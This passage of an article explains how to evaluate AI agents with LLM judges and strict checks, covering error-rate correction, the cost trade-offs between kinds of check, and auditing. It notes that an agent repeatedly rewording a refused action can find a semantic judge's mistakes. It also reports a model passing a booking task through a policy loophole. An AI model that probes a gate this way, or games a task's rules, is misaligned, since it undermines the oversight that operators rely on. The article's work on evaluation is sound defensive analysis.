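Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposed it for LLM judges. They also showed that the observed rate is too high whenever θ is below a / (a + r). For the judge in this example, this applies to any agent with a true rate below 94%.

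Judge errors also make agents look more alike. With this judge, an agent that is right half the time would score 66% and one that is right 90% of the time would score about 92%, so the real gap of 40 points would shrink to 26.

The formula divides by J, which measures how much a model can learn from a check's rewards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula on the condition that J isn't zero, but in practice J has to be well above zero. J was about 0.045 for the LLM judge in Im's study, so a one-point change in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by about 22 points, and no correction can make such a judge useful.

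A team must also allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose people labelled 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones to measure the 34% and the 2%, and the 80% came from 1,000 outputs. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82% for the true rate. Checking more outputs with the judge would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

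The correction is small in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review that used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from two different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives a J of 0.84. If it called 10% of a larger set similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%. The researchers applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the error rates were the same throughout.

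The correction's main weakness is its assumption that a judge has the same error rates on different models' outputs. This assumption saves labelling, because a team can measure the error rates on one model's outputs and reuse them for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on biology questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind.

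The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled share of correct answers for each model and uses the judge only to refine it. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5.

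On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. The judge's J was moderate for both models, and the small difference between the two values could be due to chance. A team comparing two models should therefore label some outputs from each, even if the judge seems to perform similarly on both.

*Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of agents that handle transactions, found that a judge in live use recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. When such a judge reports a failure rate of 0%, there is nothing to correct, and according to the study, that 0% sets no limit on the true rate. The study recommends that people label about 200 turns of conversation before anyone relies on a corrected figure.

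### Conditions that favour each kind of check

The cost rule explains why the right choice differs between tasks. Each of these conditions changes one part of it:

| Condition | What changes | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| The action is irreversible, such as a payment or a deletion | A false acceptance costs more | Strict check |
| The output has fixed fields | The strict check rejects fewer good outputs | Strict check |
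| The agent can cheaply try again | A false rejection costs less | Strict check |
| A model trains against the check | The semantic check may accept more and more bad outputs | Strict check |
| The output is open-ended | The strict check rejects more good outputs | Semantic check |
| Nobody has a reference for the task | A strict check can test only part of the result | Semantic check |
| A rejection does serious harm, such as delaying urgent help | A false rejection costs more | Semantic check |

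Retries can greatly reduce the number of good actions lost to a strict check. Suppose a gate tells the agent which rule its action broke, and the agent fixes the format of 80% of the good actions that the strict check wrongly rejected. Only about 20 good actions are then lost, the same as with the lenient check, and the strict check still accepts no bad ones. Apart from the extra attempts, the strict check is then better however harmful a bad action is relative to the loss of a good one. Retries help only if the format was the problem. Rephrasing an action won't get it past a rule that misstates the policy, such as the basic-economy rule that refuses permitted upgrades.

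Retries are riskier with a semantic gate than with an exact one. If each new wording of a bad action has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes is 66%. A real judge would probably be more consistent, but an agent that keeps rewording a refused request is still searching for the judge's mistakes. A gate that uses a judge should therefore limit the number of attempts.

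An irreversible action also makes it harder to estimate the average cost of a mistake. Most wrong refunds lose a few dollars, but one deleted customer database could cost more than all of them combined. If a company has never seen the worst case, the average from its records will be too low. For such actions, it is safer to first set a maximum number of false acceptances, then choose the check that stays within it with the fewest false rejections.

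Open-ended work needs a semantic check mainly because nobody can list every good result in advance. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in tau2-bench that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than in the reference solution, and Anthropic considers the loophole a better solution. An airline might agree that this was a failure, so a judge would have to be told whose interests count.

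Some strict checks are usually possible even without a reference. A company may not know the correct final state of a live request, but it can still compare the order number with its records, limit the amount and require proof of the customer's identity. Anthropic generally advises using deterministic checks where possible and LLM judges where necessary, with people reviewing selected cases. The cost rule supports this order for payments, but less strongly for tasks where a strict check would reject many good outputs to prevent mistakes that do little harm.

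### How to audit a check

An audit has to measure both error rates, and each requires different test cases. Rewrites that keep an answer's meaning, like those in Xin's audit of maths checkers, show what a check wrongly rejects. Small changes that make a good answer wrong, such as a different amount or a missing "not", show what it wrongly accepts. Both kinds of test also work on a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that generates such tests for a particular judge and its scoring instructions.

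Artificial cases show which errors are possible, but a team needs human labels on its own agent's outputs to know how common those errors are. The labelled sample should include both outputs the check accepted and outputs it rejected.

Bad actions may be too rare to find by random sampling. If 2% of actions are bad, a team would have to label about 2,500 to find 50 bad ones. Even if the check caught all 50, its actual false-acceptance rate could be almost 6%. The team can instead insert failures, as Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, did when it tested judges on 2,904 coding sessions. Inserted failures may be easier to notice than an agent's own, so a low error rate on them is only a rough guide to the error rate on real failures.

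Simple agreement with human labels is a poor summary of the results. In the invented example, a program that accepts everything agrees with the correct verdict on 98.0% of actions, compared with 97.4% for the lenient check and 90.2% for the strict check. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google therefore recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that on one benchmark, MT-Bench, this correction lowered their agreement by 33 to 41 points.

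Correcting for chance still doesn't determine which check to use. Cohen's kappa is 0 for the program that accepts everything, about 0.26 for the strict check and 0.51 for the lenient one. The lenient check is clearly better by kappa, but the strict check is better by J, with 0.90 against 0.68. Neither measure accounts for how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a team needs the two error rates separately.

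Google's guidance also suggests scoring the same output several times and comparing at least two models. These tests can reveal unclear instructions or a judge that has changed. But agreement doesn't show that a verdict is right, just as it didn't for Im's consistent judge or Kohli's panel.

An audit applies only to the version the team tested. For a judge, that means the model, its settings, the prompt, the evidence it receives and any threshold. Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give failures higher severity ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus did. If a team replaced one of these models with another and kept the same threshold, the number of alerts could change even if the agent's behaviour didn't. A strict checker's verdicts can also change with its settings. For either kind of checker, a team should keep its version fixed and rerun the labelled cases before switching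 to a new one.

Reading individual runs can reveal faults that the rates don't show. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found overly rigid grading, unclear tasks and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the company fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic also suggests writing a reference solution for each task and confirming that it passes every check. This would catch a broken check before it failed a working agent, but it can't show that other good solutions would pass.

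Published scores should come with enough of this information for readers to judge them. Fiedler recommends stating whether the score is corrected, how many labelled examples the correction used, whether those examples came from the same model, and both of the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. For the earlier example, a report could state that the judge passed 80% of 1,000 outputs, accepted 17 of 50 wrong ones and rejected 1 of 50 correct ones, and that the corrected pass rate is 72%, with an interval from 64% to 82%.
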